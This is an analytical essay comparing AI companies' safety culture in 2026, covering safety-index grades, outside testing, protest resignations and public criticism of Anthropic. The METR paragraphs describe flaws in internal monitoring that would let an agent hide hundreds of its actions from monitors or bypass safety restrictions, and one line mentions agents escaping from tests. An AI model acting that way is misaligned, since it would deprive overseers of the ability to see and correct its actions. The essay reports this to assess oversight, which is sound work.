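Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators for the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 ranking, using public documents and the companies' survey answers. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, on a scale where 4 is an A and 2 is a C. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

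The order roughly matches the releases, but Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is less than half a grade. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) puts Anthropic first in five of six areas and OpenAI first in risk assessment, because OpenAI runs a broader set of tests and works with more varied outside testers. No company scored above a C- in existential safety, which concerns plans for keeping control of very advanced AI.

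The index is not fully independent of the release decisions. Its evidence runs to 3 June 2026, so when the reviewers graded Anthropic, they knew it had restricted Mythos Preview. Counting both the restriction and the grade as evidence may count one fact twice. The cutoff also excludes Fable 5, the government's order and the agents that escaped from tests that summer. Many of the indicators concern published documents, which a company can improve without changing how it works.

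The reviewers found that the reassuring public statements of leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match the companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. They called stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". The finding about leaders' statements did not include Anthropic, but the reviewers told the company to reverse its retreat from the promise to pause.

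The reviewers' recommendations are better clues to safety culture than the grades, because several concern who can stop a launch. OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group. At Google DeepMind, the reviewers could not tell which internal body could halt a release without the executives' consent. They criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which discourages the kind of objection a safety culture depends on. At xAI, they found no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

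METR has tested something closer to daily practice. Both OpenAI and Anthropic use software to monitor their own AI agents inside the company. Customers never see these systems, so neither company gains much publicity by making them work. In October 2026 METR reported several new vulnerabilities at OpenAI, according to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026). An agent could have used one to hide hundreds of its recent actions from the monitors. Another could in principle have let OpenAI's coding agents bypass their safety restrictions and do anything the person running them could do. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability affecting the safeguards it relies on, but METR had not checked this.

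Anthropic's monitoring had weaknesses too. David Rein, a METR staff member, spent three weeks in March attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities (METR, 2026). METR considered that none of them severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on its model's sabotage risk, though Anthropic had not yet patched them all. The two exercises covered different systems seven months apart, so they are not a basis for ranking the companies. Both companies did let an outsider look for flaws and publish the result. A company that has never allowed such a test has fewer publicly known flaws, but there is less reason to be confident in its safeguards.

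Staff know more than outside testers, and in autumn 2026 two of them resigned publicly. One was Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pretraining at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he left on 8 September. *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026) reproduces a post in which Coxon wrote, "Neither company is acting responsibly." Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026).

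Hubinger's answer was his own, not Anthropic's. Amodei took a milder position in an essay the same month, writing that Anthropic had "tried to prioritize caution over speed and prudence over profit" but that the risks now required more prudence. He did not present the essay as a reply to Coxon. It is a bad sign for Anthropic's safety that Hubinger, a senior safety researcher there, thinks the company is unprepared, but he felt able to write this in public, which suggests that staff can criticise the company openly.

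David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in early October after three and a half years. Robinson had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), and objected that the company rushed from one launch to the next with too little time for care. In an Atlantic essay, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), Robinson described OpenAI's method as trial and error, in which the company releases a product, looks for problems and improves its protections. Robinson argued that this "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it continued to strengthen its safety and security measures.

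Robinson's testimony is unusually relevant because Robinson saw a dozen release decisions from the inside, and because it distinguishes a company's methods from its motives. People who sincerely care about safety can still choose to learn by releasing. That works well when failures are small and the company can correct them, as it could with DALL-E 2's filters, but badly when one failure could be a catastrophe. Robinson wanted AI companies to adopt the rigour of the nuclear power industry, where the idea of a safety culture originated.

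The two resignations don't provide a clear ranking of the companies. Coxon had worked at both and condemned both, while Robinson wrote from experience at only one. People who resign in protest are also a small and unhappy sample, like the employees who told reporters about Bard. A company that hires many people because they worry about AI will probably lose more employees in protest than one that doesn't. Judging by resignations alone might therefore lead to the absurd conclusion that xAI is better than Anthropic.

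The broadest attack on Anthropic's reputation came on 18 November, the day before its shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, organised by the Center for AI Safety, calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its main charge is that Anthropic is racing to be the first to achieve recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, even though the company warns that this could escape human control. The statement also accuses Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to win over investors and staff while quietly weakening its pledges. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November.

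*‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the signatories include safety researchers, advocates of open-source software and people who want AI built as fast as possible. Some of them would presumably object if Anthropic restricted more of its models. Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, also come from companies with a different approach to release. The long list of names therefore shows how many people distrust Anthropic, but not that they agree on what a safer company would do.

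The statement doesn't place Anthropic below its rivals either. It describes them as racing too, and singles out Anthropic because only Anthropic presents itself as a safety company. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, signed it four months after the institute's own panel had ranked Anthropic first. The two judgments are consistent, since the best of nine companies can still be unsafe, and a C+ is not a high grade. Similarly, a release restriction can be decent evidence that one company is more careful than another, but poor evidence that it is careful enough.

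In October, Amodei answered such criticism by listing sacrifices in a social media reply to the AI-safety advocate Nathan Calvin. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces and discusses the exchange. Calvin had cited deals for $500 billion of computing power, the end of the unilateral promise to pause, and a draft federal bill that would have overridden parts of state law. Amodei's examples of sacrifices included the delay of Mythos, strict biological safeguards, support for California's AI safety law when regulation was unpopular, and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. He called the computing deals ordinary business and defended the new policy as more flexible, but conceded that Anthropic could have handled some of the other matters better, including the draft bill.

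Most items on both lists have nothing to do with who may use a model, so they provide evidence about Anthropic's priorities that a launch can't, some favorable and some not. Mowshowitz accepts that the sacrifices were substantial and considers Anthropic's safety culture "relatively strong (but I think still inadequate)", but suspects that in several cases other considerations forced the decision in ways the public could not see. If that suspicion is right, even a complete list of sacrifices would overstate how many Anthropic made freely.
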